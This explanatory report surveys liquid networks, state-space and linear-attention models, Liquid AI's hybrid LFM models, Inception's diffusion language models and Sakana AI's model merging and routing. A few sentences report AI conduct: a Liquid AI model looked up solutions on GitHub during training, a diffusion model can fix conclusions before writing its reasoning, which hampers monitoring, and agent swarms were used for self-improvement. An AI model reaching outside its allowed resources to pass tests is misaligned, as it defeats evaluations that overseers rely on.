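Suppose τ is one second. When f is 0, an old value decays by about 63% in a second. When f rises to 4, the time constant drops to 0.2 seconds and the state moves quickly towards 0.8A. The neuron can therefore react quickly to a sudden change and slowly when the input is calm. Hasani and his co-workers proved that the time constant and the state stay within fixed limits however large the input gets, which is useful in software that controls a machine. The equation is loosely based on models of nerve cells in small animals.

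A computer has to solve this equation in several small steps for each input, which is slow. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) describes a later version, the closed-form continuous network, that replaces the steps with a single calculation and is just as accurate. The original networks outperformed competing models on most of 11 prediction tasks, but all of these tasks involved time series. A language model also has to retain names, numbers and instructions from thousands of tokens earlier.

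### A memory of fixed size

State-space models are a closer match for language. In their simplest form, they update a memory h at every token:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, yₜ = C hₜ.

Here xₜ is the input at position t, yₜ is the output, and A, B and C are tables of numbers (this A is unrelated to the one above). Each update overwrites the old memory, so h stays the same size, but old inputs fade or blur together. If A were the single number 0.9, 35% of an input would remain after ten steps and about 0.5% after 50.

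S4, an influential early model, used a specially structured A to preserve information for longer, but it treated every token the same way. *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention* (2026) traces the development from S4 to Mamba, a 2023 design in which the current token influences how much the model keeps and how much it writes. This mechanism resembles the liquid time constant, and Hasani's group had built a similar one into S4, calling the result Liquid-S4.

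Linear attention reaches much the same place from the other direction. It adds the product of each token's key and value to one running table S:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, output = Sₜᵀqₜ = Σ (kᵢ · qₜ) vᵢ.

If the query q matches one key and is at right angles to all the others, the output is exactly the value stored with that key. But when each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can all be at right angles to each other. Once the text contains more keys than that, each query also picks up pieces of other tokens' values. *Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025) estimates that a typical table of this size takes as much memory as ordinary attention uses for only 64 tokens.

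### What a fixed memory forgets

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model with a fixed-size memory can't reliably copy a random text that contains more information than the memory can hold. For example, a memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000 bits. Each random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so this memory can hold at most about 2,050 of them. *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models* (2025) proves a similar limit for looking up entries in a table, which requires memory that grows in proportion to the number of entries.

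Existing models fail well before they reach this ceiling. Jelassi and colleagues gave language models an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although the Mamba models were slightly better at predicting ordinary text. Order also matters. In another test, small fixed-memory models did very well when they saw the search key before the text, because they could ignore everything that didn't match. When the key came last, they had to remember the whole text, and they did badly on texts longer than those in training.

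This weakness is easy to miss because linear-attention models and hybrids are about as good as transformers on short texts, as *Alleviating Forgetfulness of Linear Attention by Hybrid Sparse Attention* (2025) confirms. Transformers do better on retrieval. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured the difference by training a transformer and four linear-attention models, each with about 340 million parameters, on the same text. Their average errors on most tokens were almost equal. But when a rare token reappeared after the same preceding token, at least 512 tokens after its first mention, the transformer typically gave it 1.7 to 2.3 times as much probability as the linear-attention models did.

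Size was not the main cause. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single linear-attention layer purely on recall, it retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a text of about 16,000 tokens. Ordinary text provides little training in this skill, since recall helps predict only about 1.7% of tokens. They then changed the last fifth of training so that some sentences appeared twice and predictions that depend on distant text counted for more. This closed the long-distance gap with the normally trained transformer but made general prediction slightly worse. If the result holds for models thousands of times larger, better training could fix much of the problem without attention. For now, the usual fix is to put some attention layers back.

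### From liquid networks to hybrids

Liquid AI announced its first Liquid Foundation Models in September 2024, with about 1, 3 and 40 billion parameters. It kept their weights and most details of their design private. It published the weights of the second generation, LFM2, and explained how it chose the design in Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025). The engineers assembled candidate networks from a menu of layers and judged them in three ways:

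- They trained each candidate on the same reference data and scored it on more than 50 internal evaluations.
- They ran it on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra phone and an AMD laptop, and measured its speed.
- They recorded the most memory it used on texts of 4,000 and 32,000 tokens.

Liquid AI's researchers rejected any network that was too slow or needed too much memory, then favoured those with the best trade-offs between quality, speed and memory. An earlier prototype had relied on easier measures, such as prediction error and cache size, but these poorly predicted how a model performed on real tasks and devices.

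Liquid AI tested its options on real devices, including Mamba, linear attention, and its founders' own Liquid-S4 and closed-form liquid networks. The search repeatedly selected short convolutions with a few attention layers instead. Adding state-space or linear-attention layers did not improve overall quality, and it usually made the model slower or increased its memory use.

The layer that won is very simple. For each token, it computes a list of values u and two lists of gates, b and c, and then calculates

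cₜ × (w₀bₜuₜ + w₁bₜ₋₁uₜ₋₁ + w₂bₜ₋₂uₜ₋₂),

where the w's are learned weights. The layer mixes a token with the two before it, and the gates let the input decide how much of each gets through. Liquid AI writes that liquid networks inspired this adaptive processing. The resemblance is thin, because the layer has no time constant and no running memory, and many unrelated networks also use gates.

LFM2.5 followed in January 2026 with the same architecture. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2.5* attributes the model's improvement to reinforcement learning and an increase in training data from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens, both standard ways to improve language models.

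For LFM3, released on October 27, 2026, Liquid AI extended the search to 14 combinations of device and software, including a Raspberry Pi and Qualcomm's AI chip. When the engineers tried replacing some of the convolutions, attention over a 256-token window gave the best balance of quality and speed. They also widened the convolutions from three tokens to seven. In the finished model, 13 of the 24 layers are short convolutions and the other 11 are some form of attention, so "Liquid" is now more a company and brand name than a description of the network.

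LFM2's search is limited evidence against state-space models in general. It covered only small models that serve one user at a time, and the company's evaluation suite is private. The search also predates the latest version of Mamba.

### How much memory a hybrid saves

If LFM3's attention layers have the same dimensions as those in LFM2-1.2B, they have eight sets of keys and values, with 64 numbers in each key or value. Each token would then add 2 × 8 × 64 = 1,024 numbers, or 2,048 bytes at two bytes per number, to the cache of each layer that attends to the whole text. Only six of LFM3's layers keep such a cache.

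| Length of text | Cache with 6 full-attention layers | Cache with 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 0.10 GB | 0.40 GB |
| 32,768 tokens | 0.40 GB | 1.61 GB |
| 262,144 tokens | 3.22 GB | 12.88 GB |

The five layers with a 256-token window need only 2.6 megabytes in total, however long the text is, and the convolutions need even less. The hybrid therefore needs a quarter of the memory. But its cache still grows with the text, and at the longest length LFM3 accepts, the cache would be about three times as large as the model itself, which takes up about 1 GB when compressed.

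The time savings are less consistent. Liquid AI tested two of IBM's Granite models, a transformer and a hybrid, each with a nominal 350 million parameters. The table shows their speeds in tokens per second with a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.

| | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, reading the prompt | 210 | 594 |
| Phone, writing the answer | 71 | 119 |
| Laptop, reading the prompt | 2,938 | 4,250 |
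| Laptop, writing the answer | 166 | 123 |

The hybrid was much faster on the phone but slower at generating text on the laptop. LFM2-1.2B was 1.3 to 1.7 times faster than Meta's Llama-3.2-1B in all four phone tests. But Google's Gemma-3-1B, a transformer that reduces computation by limiting most of its attention layers to a window of recent tokens, processed prompts faster than LFM2-1.2B. Changing how a transformer uses attention can evidently bring much of the same benefit as replacing the transformer.

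### What the small models can and can't do

Liquid AI compared LFM3-1.7B with several larger models, including two from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Test | LFM3-1.7B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in business apps (AutomationBench) | 41.3 | 8.7 | 15.1 |
| Tasks in a web browser (WebArena-Verified) | 38.4 | 21.9 | 28.9 |
| Calling software tools (BFCL V4) | 71.4 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
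| Following instructions (IFBench) | 73.0 | 38.2 | 48.8 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 43.4 | 41.2 | 51.2 |
| Work in a command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 12.9 | 13.5 | 18.0 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 63.4 | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| Finding facts in 128,000 tokens (RULER) | 65.6 | 84.6 | 87.1 |

LFM3 beats a model more than five times its size at using tools and following instructions, but loses to it on agentic coding, knowledge and recall from very long texts. These are impressive results for a model that fits on a phone, but they provide little evidence about convolutions. Liquid AI trained LFM3 inside the kind of agent software that it expects customers to use, and separating the effect of the training from that of the layers would require a matched-compute comparison. Attention layers don't guarantee good recall. The earlier LFM2.5-2.6B, also a hybrid with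 attention, scored 1.2 on the same RULER test.

A small model can store fewer facts, but it can learn to decline questions it can't answer. On AA-Omniscience, a quiz that penalises wrong answers, LFM3's published scores imply that it got about 7% of questions right and another 7% wrong, and declined the rest. Qwen3.5-9B got 13% right and about 41% wrong. This is a big change since January, when LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking scored −83 on a scale from −100 to 100, according to *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*. Liquid AI advised customers not to use that earlier model for programming or knowledge-intensive tasks.

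Small reasoning models also tend to get stuck in loops. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B repeated the same phrase over and over in 10.2% of its attempts at hard mathematics and coding problems. The company found the token at which each loop began and trained the model to prefer other tokens at that point, which cut the rate to 1.4%.

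The company also makes a larger model for laptops. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) describes a network that has 24 billion parameters but uses only two billion of them to process each token. Each of its main blocks contains 64 small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to four of them. The model generates 184 tokens a second on an Apple M5 Max chip, up to 1.7 times as fast as comparable models. Much of that speed comes from using so few parameters at a time, as many transformers also do. All 24 billion parameters still have to fit in memory, which takes about 12 GB at four bits each.

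Its scores have the same pattern as LFM3's. It beat Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on AutomationBench, 27.7 to 8.7, but lost on SWE-bench Verified, 51.0 to 66.2. During training, the model sometimes looked up solutions on sites such as GitHub, so Liquid AI tightened its controls and ran the published tests in sealed environments.

### Backers, and the spread of the idea

AMD led a $250 million investment in Liquid AI in December 2024 that valued the company at more than $2 billion. AMD, Qualcomm and Ambarella endorsed LFM3 at its launch. They make chips for laptops, phones and cameras and gain if customers run AI on devices, so their praise is weak evidence that customers want to. Anyone can download LFM3 and adapt it on a single graphics chip, which helps it spread but also puts copies beyond Liquid AI's control.

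Cartesia, a startup in San Francisco, has stayed closer to state-space models, which it uses to generate speech. One of its founders, Albert Gu, helped invent both S4 and Mamba. Cartesia also supported the research for *Mamba-3* (2026), which improves how the model's memory changes from token to token. One version of Mamba-3 takes longer to train but predicts text better and runs at speeds competitive with Mamba-2's. *Mamba-3* reports tests of the model both alone and in hybrids with attention.

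Large developers have adopted hybrids too. Nvidia has combined Mamba layers with attention in its Nemotron models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both from autumn 2025, have three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, so a quarter of their layers keep a full cache, the same share as in LFM3. These companies train far larger models than Liquid AI does and use more efficient layers to get more from scaling. Customers no longer have to buy hybrids from a startup, so Liquid AI's advantage now comes more from fitting models to particular devices than from the hybrid design.

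## Inception and language models that generate text by diffusion

Inception also sells language models on cost and speed, but its Mercury models save time by filling in many tokens at once. They are several times as fast as ordinary models of similar quality. However, tokens filled in together can contradict each other. This does the most harm in work such as mathematics, where one wrong step ruins the answer.

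### Learning to fill in blanks

Diffusion models for images, such as World Labs' Atlas, learn to remove random noise that developers add to pictures. Developers can't add such noise directly to words, because adding 0.3 to "cat" means nothing. Most open-source diffusion language models therefore use blanks, or masks, that hide tokens as the noise, as Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) explain in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*.

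The best-known open example is LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. Each training step has four parts:

1. Software takes a stretch of text x and draws a random number t between 0 and 1.
2. It hides each token with probability t.
3. A transformer predicts all the hidden tokens. Its attention draws on the tokens to the right of a blank as well as those to the left.
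4. Training adjusts the parameters to give the hidden tokens a higher probability.

The loss is

loss = −average of [(1/t) × sum over hidden positions i of log p(xᵢ | xₜ)],

where xₜ is the text with its blanks, and the average runs over many texts, values of t and choices of blanks. The factor 1/t makes up for the varying number of blanks. In a text of 100 tokens, a t of 0.1 hides about ten tokens and a t of 0.5 hides about 50. Dividing by t scales both sums up to what 100 hidden tokens would contribute. BERT, an older Google network for analysing text, learned in nearly the same way but always hid the same share of tokens. LLaDA practises on everything from a nearly complete text to a row of blanks, so it can also write from nothing.

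This loss is only an upper bound on the error that an autoregressive model minimises:

−log p(x) ≤ loss, on average.

An autoregressive model generates text in only one order, so multiplying its token probabilities gives the exact probability of a text. A diffusion model can fill in the same text in many orders, which may give different probabilities. Suppose a model has two equally likely orders and produces a sentence with probability 0.2 in one and 0.05 in the other. The sentence's true probability is the average, 0.125, which has a negative logarithm of 2.08. The loss instead averages the negative logarithms of the two probabilities, which gives 2.30. A diffusion model can therefore be better than its loss suggests, and comparing that loss with an autoregressive model's loss puts the diffusion model at a disadvantage.

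### Writing a sentence in three passes

To answer a question, the software puts a row of blanks after it. On each pass, the network predicts every blank. The software keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and blanks out the rest again. Suppose that a user asks for the capital of France, that the answer has six tokens and that the software keeps two per pass. With invented probabilities, generation might go like this:

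| Pass | Text before the pass | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ | The (0.93), Paris (0.97) |
| 2 | The ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ Paris | of (0.96), is (0.95) |
| 3 | The ▢ of ▢ is Paris | capital (0.98), France (0.99) |

The network runs three times instead of six. "Paris" appears early because the question determines it, and the network can then use it to choose the words in between. A model can also settle on a conclusion before it writes the reasoning that leads up to it, which makes monitoring harder.

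Diffusion is fast because it can settle several tokens each time a chip fetches the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. If a model has ten billion parameters of one byte each, a chip that reads three terabytes a second can fetch them all 300 times a second. An autoregressive model needs one fetch per token, so it can write at most 300 tokens a second for one user. A diffusion model that settles ten tokens per fetch raises the limit to 3,000, although the arithmetic may become the bottleneck before that. The advantage shrinks on a busy server, where an autoregressive model can use each fetch to write a token for many users at once. Diffusion is therefore better at reducing one user's wait than at reducing the cost of serving many users.

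### Why tokens filled in together can clash

Within a pass, the network gives each blank its own probabilities, and the software picks each token independently. Suppose a sentence begins "She moved to" and ends with two blanks, and New York and Los Angeles are equally likely. The first blank is equally likely to be "New" or "Los", and the second "York" or "Angeles". Filling both in one pass produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time, whereas filling one blank per pass always produces a real city.

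Better training can't fix this, because the network's probability for each blank is already correct. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, measure the unavoidable error by the total correlation of the tokens:

C = H(y₁) + H(y₂) + … − H(y₁, y₂, …),

where H is uncertainty in bits. In the example, each word has one bit of uncertainty on its own. The pair also has only one bit, because either word determines the other. C is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. When tokens don't depend on each other, C is zero and filling them in together does no harm.

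Kang and colleagues calculated C for simple operations on lists. It is zero for copying a list and never exceeds 1.44 bits for replacing one random item. For shuffling, it grows without limit as the list gets longer, because each item may appear only once. With ten items, a model that fills two positions per pass produces a valid shuffle about 25% of the time, and one that fills all ten at once succeeds about once in 2,800 attempts. When they fine-tuned a version of LLaDA on shuffling, its accuracy fell in the same pattern. An autoregressive model avoids this problem because it can check which items it has already used.

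### Fluent text and correct text

How much these clashes matter depends on the task. In *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025) distinguish between fluency, which they measure token by token, and the chance that a text contains any error. In simple artificial languages where each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones, a masked diffusion model can become nearly as fluent as possible in a number of passes that does not grow with the length of the text. But the researchers also constructed a language with 16 tokens in which the number of passes must grow in proportion to the length to keep texts free of errors, so the speed advantage disappears.

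LeCun's formula for compounding errors applies here too, with passes in place of tokens. If a model writes a 1,000-token proof in 100 passes, and each pass has a 1% chance of a clash, the proof has a 37% chance of containing no clashes.

Feng and colleagues saw the same split in real models. A small diffusion model needed only 32 passes to write 1,024 tokens as fluently as GPT-2 medium, an old OpenAI model of similar size, and it was 2.28 times as fast. But on school mathematics problems, a diffusion model's accuracy dropped sharply when it had fewer passes than the answer had tokens. These models were small and early. The negative theorem shows only that some languages are this hard, and English or computer code may be easier.

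Later theory has made the favourable result look weaker. According to *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025), the number of passes that Feng's guarantee requires grows exponentially with how far back each token depends on others. For a 1,000-token text in which each token depends on the nine before it, that comes to roughly nine million passes, though a real model may need far fewer.

*From Bits to Rounds* (2025) studies text generation in which each pass keeps only the predictions the network is confident about. It proves that the minimum number of passes is proportional to the amount of information in the text. A token with a probability of 0.9 carries only 0.15 bits, so a pass that keeps only such tokens adds little information. Predictable text is therefore faster to generate than surprising text.

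Confidence is also an imperfect guide to which tokens will clash. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) estimated the total correlation for groups of tokens in four masked diffusion models. In three of them, even the best predictor based on each blank's separate probabilities was off by about one bit, which is as large as the whole error in the New York example.

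### More passes, blocks and second thoughts

The simplest remedy is to use more passes. Kang and colleagues proved that the smallest achievable error falls with more passes and reaches zero at one token per pass, which eliminates the speed advantage. A common compromise is to keep every prediction with a probability above a threshold, such as 90%, or the single best one when none qualifies. This works for shuffling, because no item reaches the threshold until only one is left. But it fails at replacing one random item in a list of 20. Each item has a 95% chance of staying the same, so every position passes the threshold and the software copies the list unchanged. *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) instead trains the model to choose an order that keeps strongly dependent tokens in separate passes.

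Block-wise generation divides the answer into blocks, writes them from left to right and uses diffusion only within each block. The model is therefore autoregressive from one block to the next. Kuleshov and colleagues list block sizes of 32 tokens for LLaDA and 256 for a Google model. Blocks mainly solve two problems. The original LLaDA model needed the length of its answer in advance, and it could not reuse the keys and values that attention had already computed. With blocks, a model can keep adding text until the answer is complete, and it can store the keys and values of finished blocks.

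In plain masked diffusion, a token stays in place once the software has kept it, so an early mistake is as permanent as in an autoregressive model. Re-masking allows corrections by hiding some of the kept tokens, which the network then predicts again with more of the text in place. Kuleshov and colleagues report that increasing the number of passes from 1,024 to 4,096 raised the quality of re-masked text from 0.40 to 0.66, on a scale where an autoregressive model scored 0.76. But 4,096 passes is more than one per token for any text shorter than 4,096 tokens. Another method, uniform-state diffusion, starts from random tokens instead of blanks and can revise any of them at every step.

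Diffusion models still trade speed against quality. Kuleshov and colleagues write that the models can often produce a good answer slowly but struggle to produce it quickly, and they list this as an open problem. The admission is more credible because Kuleshov co-founded Inception.

### From Stanford to Mercury

In 2024, Stefano Ermon of Stanford and his colleagues Aaron Lou and Chenlin Meng published SEDD, a diffusion model for text. It learned how much more probable one version of a text is than another, and it performed comparably to autoregressive models. Other researchers, including Kuleshov's group at Cornell, soon got better results from the simpler masking method. Inception started the same year, with Ermon as chief executive.

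Inception introduced its first Mercury models in February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Inception raises $50 million to bring fast, affordable diffusion models*. The same month, Nie and colleagues posted the LLaDA paper, which showed publicly how well diffusion could work for text. LLaDA had eight billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. It scored 65.9% on MMLU, compared with 65.4% for Meta's LLaMA3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. But LLaMA3 scored higher on a set of harder reasoning tasks, 57.6% to 49.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B scored 74.2% on MMLU after training on 18 trillion tokens. LLaDA beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at recalling the line that comes before a given line of a poem, which is hard for a model that has only learned to continue text.

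Mercury 2 added reasoning, and Inception calls it the first diffusion language model with that ability. Mercury 2 was five to ten times as fast as leading laboratories' small models, according to TWIML AI's *The Race to Production-Grade Diffusion LLMs with Stefano Ermon* (2026). Two more models followed in autumn 2026, within six weeks of each other. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports a 40% improvement in quality over Mercury 2.

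| | Mercury 2.5 | Mercury 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | September 8, 2026 | October 19, 2026 |
| Speed on Nvidia chips | 1,107 tokens a second | 1,068 tokens a second |
| Longest text accepted | 260,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Standard price per million input tokens | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Standard price per million output tokens | $0.75 | $0.70 |
| Models Inception compares it with | GPT-5.6 Luna (Low), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 |

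Mercury 3 has more than 40 times as many parameters as Mercury 1 and scores about three times as high across standard benchmarks. Inception has not disclosed the number of parameters, and Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, suspects this is because the number is small compared with the trillion or so in the largest models. It may still be well above 100 billion, since Ant Group had reached that size with LLaDA2.0 in December 2025, and Inception believed in September that Mercury 2.5 was the largest diffusion language model anyone had trained. Inception counts total parameters, so Mercury 3 may use only some of them for each token, as Liquid AI's laptop model does. That would help explain how it grew so much without slowing down.

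### Fast, but against small rivals

Mercury 3 outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 across a range of benchmarks and runs four to eight times as fast. Luna and Haiku are their makers' small, fast models, some way below the strongest models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A diffusion model can therefore compete with small commercial models, but Kuleshov and colleagues noted that month that no diffusion model had yet been trained with the parameters, data and compute of the strongest autoregressive ones. There is also dispute over how much more training compute a diffusion model needs to learn as much as an autoregressive one.

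TinyFish AI, an Inception customer that makes web-browsing agents, reported that Mercury 3 completed half of 50 navigation tasks on live websites, significantly more than OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. With only 50 tasks, though, a score of 50% is compatible with a true success rate from about 36% to 64%.

The speed matters most when software calls a model many times in a row. An agent that makes 20 calls and gets 500 tokens back each time waits for 10,000 tokens, which takes about nine seconds at 1,068 tokens a second. A model four to eight times slower would take 37 to 75 seconds.

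The price advantage is less secure. Inception halved Mercury 3's prices at launch, to $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.35 per million output tokens. Hiner calculates that this matches Luna and Haiku on input and undercuts them by 35% on output. If so, output from those models costs about $0.54 per million tokens, and Mercury 3 at its standard price would cost twice as much for input and about 30% more for output. Ermon told Hiner that work in progress might let Inception make the launch price permanent.

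Inception also used swarms of Mercury 3 agents to increase the model's speed by 16%, on top of what the company's engineers had achieved. Inception calls this recursive self-improvement, but a single gain in speed is a modest example because it does not show that the improved model could find further improvements.

Speed might eventually produce more capable models too. A 50,000-token chain of thought takes 47 seconds at Mercury 3's speed and three to six minutes on the slower models. Kuleshov and colleagues argue that faster generation would let a model do more reasoning in the same time and learn from more attempts during reinforcement learning. One obstacle is that clashes do the most harm in long reasoning. The other is that standard reinforcement learning methods need the probability that the model gave to each attempt, which a diffusion model can usually only estimate.

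### Customers and money

Inception's customers mostly buy its models for their fast responses. OpenCall, which makes AI agents that answer the phone, cut its typical response time from 0.4 seconds to under 0.2 seconds by switching to Mercury. The slowest 1% of its responses went from taking several minutes to about a second. Octen AI, which provides search for smart glasses, measured a typical wait of 2.2 seconds from question to answer with Mercury 3, including 0.9 seconds for the model.

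Augment Code, a maker of programming tools, uses Mercury to shorten the record of a long coding session so that the main model can continue the session. Mercury cut the time for this from about 150 seconds to 27 and the cost by 90%. In work like this, a diffusion model handles frequent small jobs for a stronger model rather than replacing it. Inception seems to accept that role, since alongside Mercury 2.5 it previewed Mercury Router, which uses a diffusion model to send each request to whichever company's model suits it best.

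In November 2025, Inception announced $50 million in funding led by Menlo Ventures. The venture arms of Nvidia, Microsoft, Snowflake and Databricks also invested. VCBacked's funding data page, *Inception* (2025), still listed the company's total as $50 million in June 2026, about a twentieth of what AMI Labs raised.

### The large companies' diffusion models

Google demonstrated Gemini Diffusion in May 2025, three months after the first Mercury models. In June 2026 it released DiffusionGemma, a model with 26 billion parameters that anyone can download. The model uses uniform-state diffusion, so it can correct tokens while generating text. Google trained it starting from the weights of Gemma, an existing autoregressive model.

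Nvidia, one of Inception's investors, has developed Nemotron Diffusion models with 3 billion to 35 billion parameters. Nvidia reports that they generate two to eight times as many tokens per second as comparable autoregressive models at similar quality. The same model can also generate one token at a time, so a developer can use diffusion for easy tasks and switch to this slower mode for hard ones.

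In China, ByteDance published Seed Diffusion in August 2025. Kang and colleagues cite it and Mercury as evidence that diffusion models can match the quality of autoregressive ones. Ant Group, which worked on LLaDA with Renmin University, has built the largest diffusion language model with published weights. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes this 100-billion-parameter version of LLaDA. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a smaller new model, with eight billion parameters, that outperforms the original LLaDA.

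The conversion of Gemma is probably the most worrying of these projects for Inception, because a lab that has a strong autoregressive model can turn it into a diffusion model without repeating most of the training. Inception's lead therefore depends on keeping quality high at full speed, where even its co-founder sees unsolved problems.

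## Sakana AI: merging and coordinating existing models

Sakana AI also relies on models that other companies have trained. It first became known for merging the weights of small open models, and its main product, Fugu, passes each request to one or more large models. Both methods can produce better results than any of the individual models they use.

### Ha's case for constraint and groups

David Ha and Llion Jones, both former Google researchers, founded Sakana in July 2023 with Ren Ito, a former diplomat who had worked at the AI company Stability AI. The name is Japanese for fish, and Ha says that intelligence lies in the school rather than in any single fish. He also gives a practical reason for the company's approach in The Standard's *Top Japan start up Sakana AI touts nature inspired tech*, saying that a new company building yet another gigantic model has little chance of success, especially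 in Japan, where the resources to run large data centres are scarce.

According to Sakana AI, Ha illustrated the value of constraint at the October symposium with an experiment from about ten years ago. Software had to design both the body of a two-legged robot and its neural network. When Ha made it minimise size and energy use, the software produced a small robot that walked like an insect. Without constraints, it produced a giant robot with no brain that fell over towards the goal. The limits on the body ruled out this shortcut, which is different from a limit on computing power producing a better brain. Sakana AI was more careful when it announced its Series B, its latest funding round, calling it "debatable" whether intelligence needs such constraints to emerge.

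The economic argument is easier to defend. Someone else has already paid to train the open models, so combining them can be cheap.

### Evolving a merged model

Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) introduced Sakana's best-known method in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. Models fine-tuned from the same base have the same parameters in the same positions, so software can combine them number by number:

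merged = base + w₁(model₁ − base) + w₂(model₂ − base) + w₃(model₃ − base).

Each bracket is the change from fine-tuning, and each w sets how much of it to keep. Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 in a Japanese model and 0.54 in a mathematics model. Keeping half of the first change and all of the second gives 0.50 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.58. The method also discards many of the changes before adding them, so that the models interfere with each other less.

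Every layer can have its own proportions, which makes good recipes hard to find by hand. An evolutionary search finds them instead:

1. It draws a set of recipes at random.
2. It builds a merged model from each and counts the correct answers on a set of practice problems.
3. It draws new recipes that resemble the best ones.
4. After about 1,000 recipes, it keeps the one with the highest score.

Most of the computation goes into running the merged models on the practice problems, and none of it into training them.

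Another version leaves the weights unchanged and sends data through layers taken from two models. If each model has 32 layers, the software arranges three copies of all 64 in a row. A search then chooses which of the 192 layers to use and which to skip, from 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, possible combinations. A layer is trained on numbers like those its usual predecessor produces, so the search also finds factors that rescale the data as it passes between layers.

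Akiba and colleagues tested both versions by trying to make a model that could do mathematics in Japanese. They started with Shisa Gamma, a Japanese-language model, and two models trained for mathematics in English, WizardMath and Abel. Each had seven billion parameters. The test was 250 school word problems, and an answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

| Model | Mathematics in Japanese | General Japanese tests |
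|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6% | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4% | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0% | 56.5 |
| Merged weights (all three) | 52.0% | 70.5 |
| Mixed layers (Abel and Shisa Gamma) | 36.4% | 53.2 |
| Both methods | 55.2% | 66.2 |

Sakana became known for this result because, as Sacra's *EvoLLM-JP 7B Outperforms 70B* notes, the merged model beat earlier Japanese models ten times its size. But a mathematics model that solved a problem correctly in English got no credit, so some of the gain probably came from getting the model to write in Japanese rather than from better mathematics. Mixing layers also worked much less well than merging weights. Adding layer mixing to the merged model produced eight more correct answers out of 250, which could be chance, and lowered the score for general Japanese.

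A search that picks the best of 1,000 recipes favors lucky ones. The practice set had 1,069 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If 1,000 recipes were equally good and their errors independent, the winner would look about five points better than it was. Akiba and colleagues avoided this bias by reporting scores on separate problems, and a 22-point lead over the best source model is far too large to be luck. Merging the weights also improved general Japanese ability, which the search had not selected for. But the practice and test problems came from the same collection, so the experiment gives little evidence about harder or different mathematics.

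A more serious limit is that merging requires access to the models' weights, and the models usually need compatible designs, as Sakana AI acknowledges in its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their best models, so nobody outside those companies can merge them.

### The Continuous Thought Machine

Some of Sakana's research aims to replace the transformer. In September 2026, Sakana AI (2026) announced a Frontier Intelligence Group to look for other designs. The company argues that current systems produce confident-sounding falsehoods, perform poorly in new situations and use a lot of energy. Jones had recently questioned in a debate whether scaling the transformer would be enough.

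The Continuous Thought Machine, from May 2025, is an earlier attempt. In most networks, an artificial neuron turns its current input into a single number. Here the network takes many internal steps over the same input, and each neuron has a small network of its own that reads the recent history of its incoming signals. The model then measures how closely two neurons, i and j, rise and fall together:

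synchronisation = zᵢ(1)zⱼ(1) + zᵢ(2)zⱼ(2) + … + zᵢ(t)zⱼ(t),

where z(t) is a neuron's output at step t. These values, for many pairs of neurons, become the representation from which the model works out its answer and which part of an image to attend to next.

Sakana's researchers tested the Continuous Thought Machine on solving mazes, recognizing photos, sorting numbers and determining whether a sequence has an odd or even number of negative values. It can use fewer steps on easy photos than on hard ones. But its accuracy on ImageNet was about 72%, below LeJEPA's 79%. These tasks also provide almost no evidence about whether the design could compete with transformers at language.

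### How Fugu delegates

Fugu, which Sakana launched in June 2026 after a trial in the spring, avoids the problem of closed weights by using other companies' models as they are. A customer sends a request to one address, a trained coordinator selects which models will handle it, and the customer gets one answer back. At launch, the pool included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

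Combining models helps only if they fail on different questions. If one model solves 70% of a set and another solves 60%, a coordinator that always picks the right model will solve only 70% when the stronger model solves everything the weaker one does. If the models' successes are independent, it will solve 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88%.

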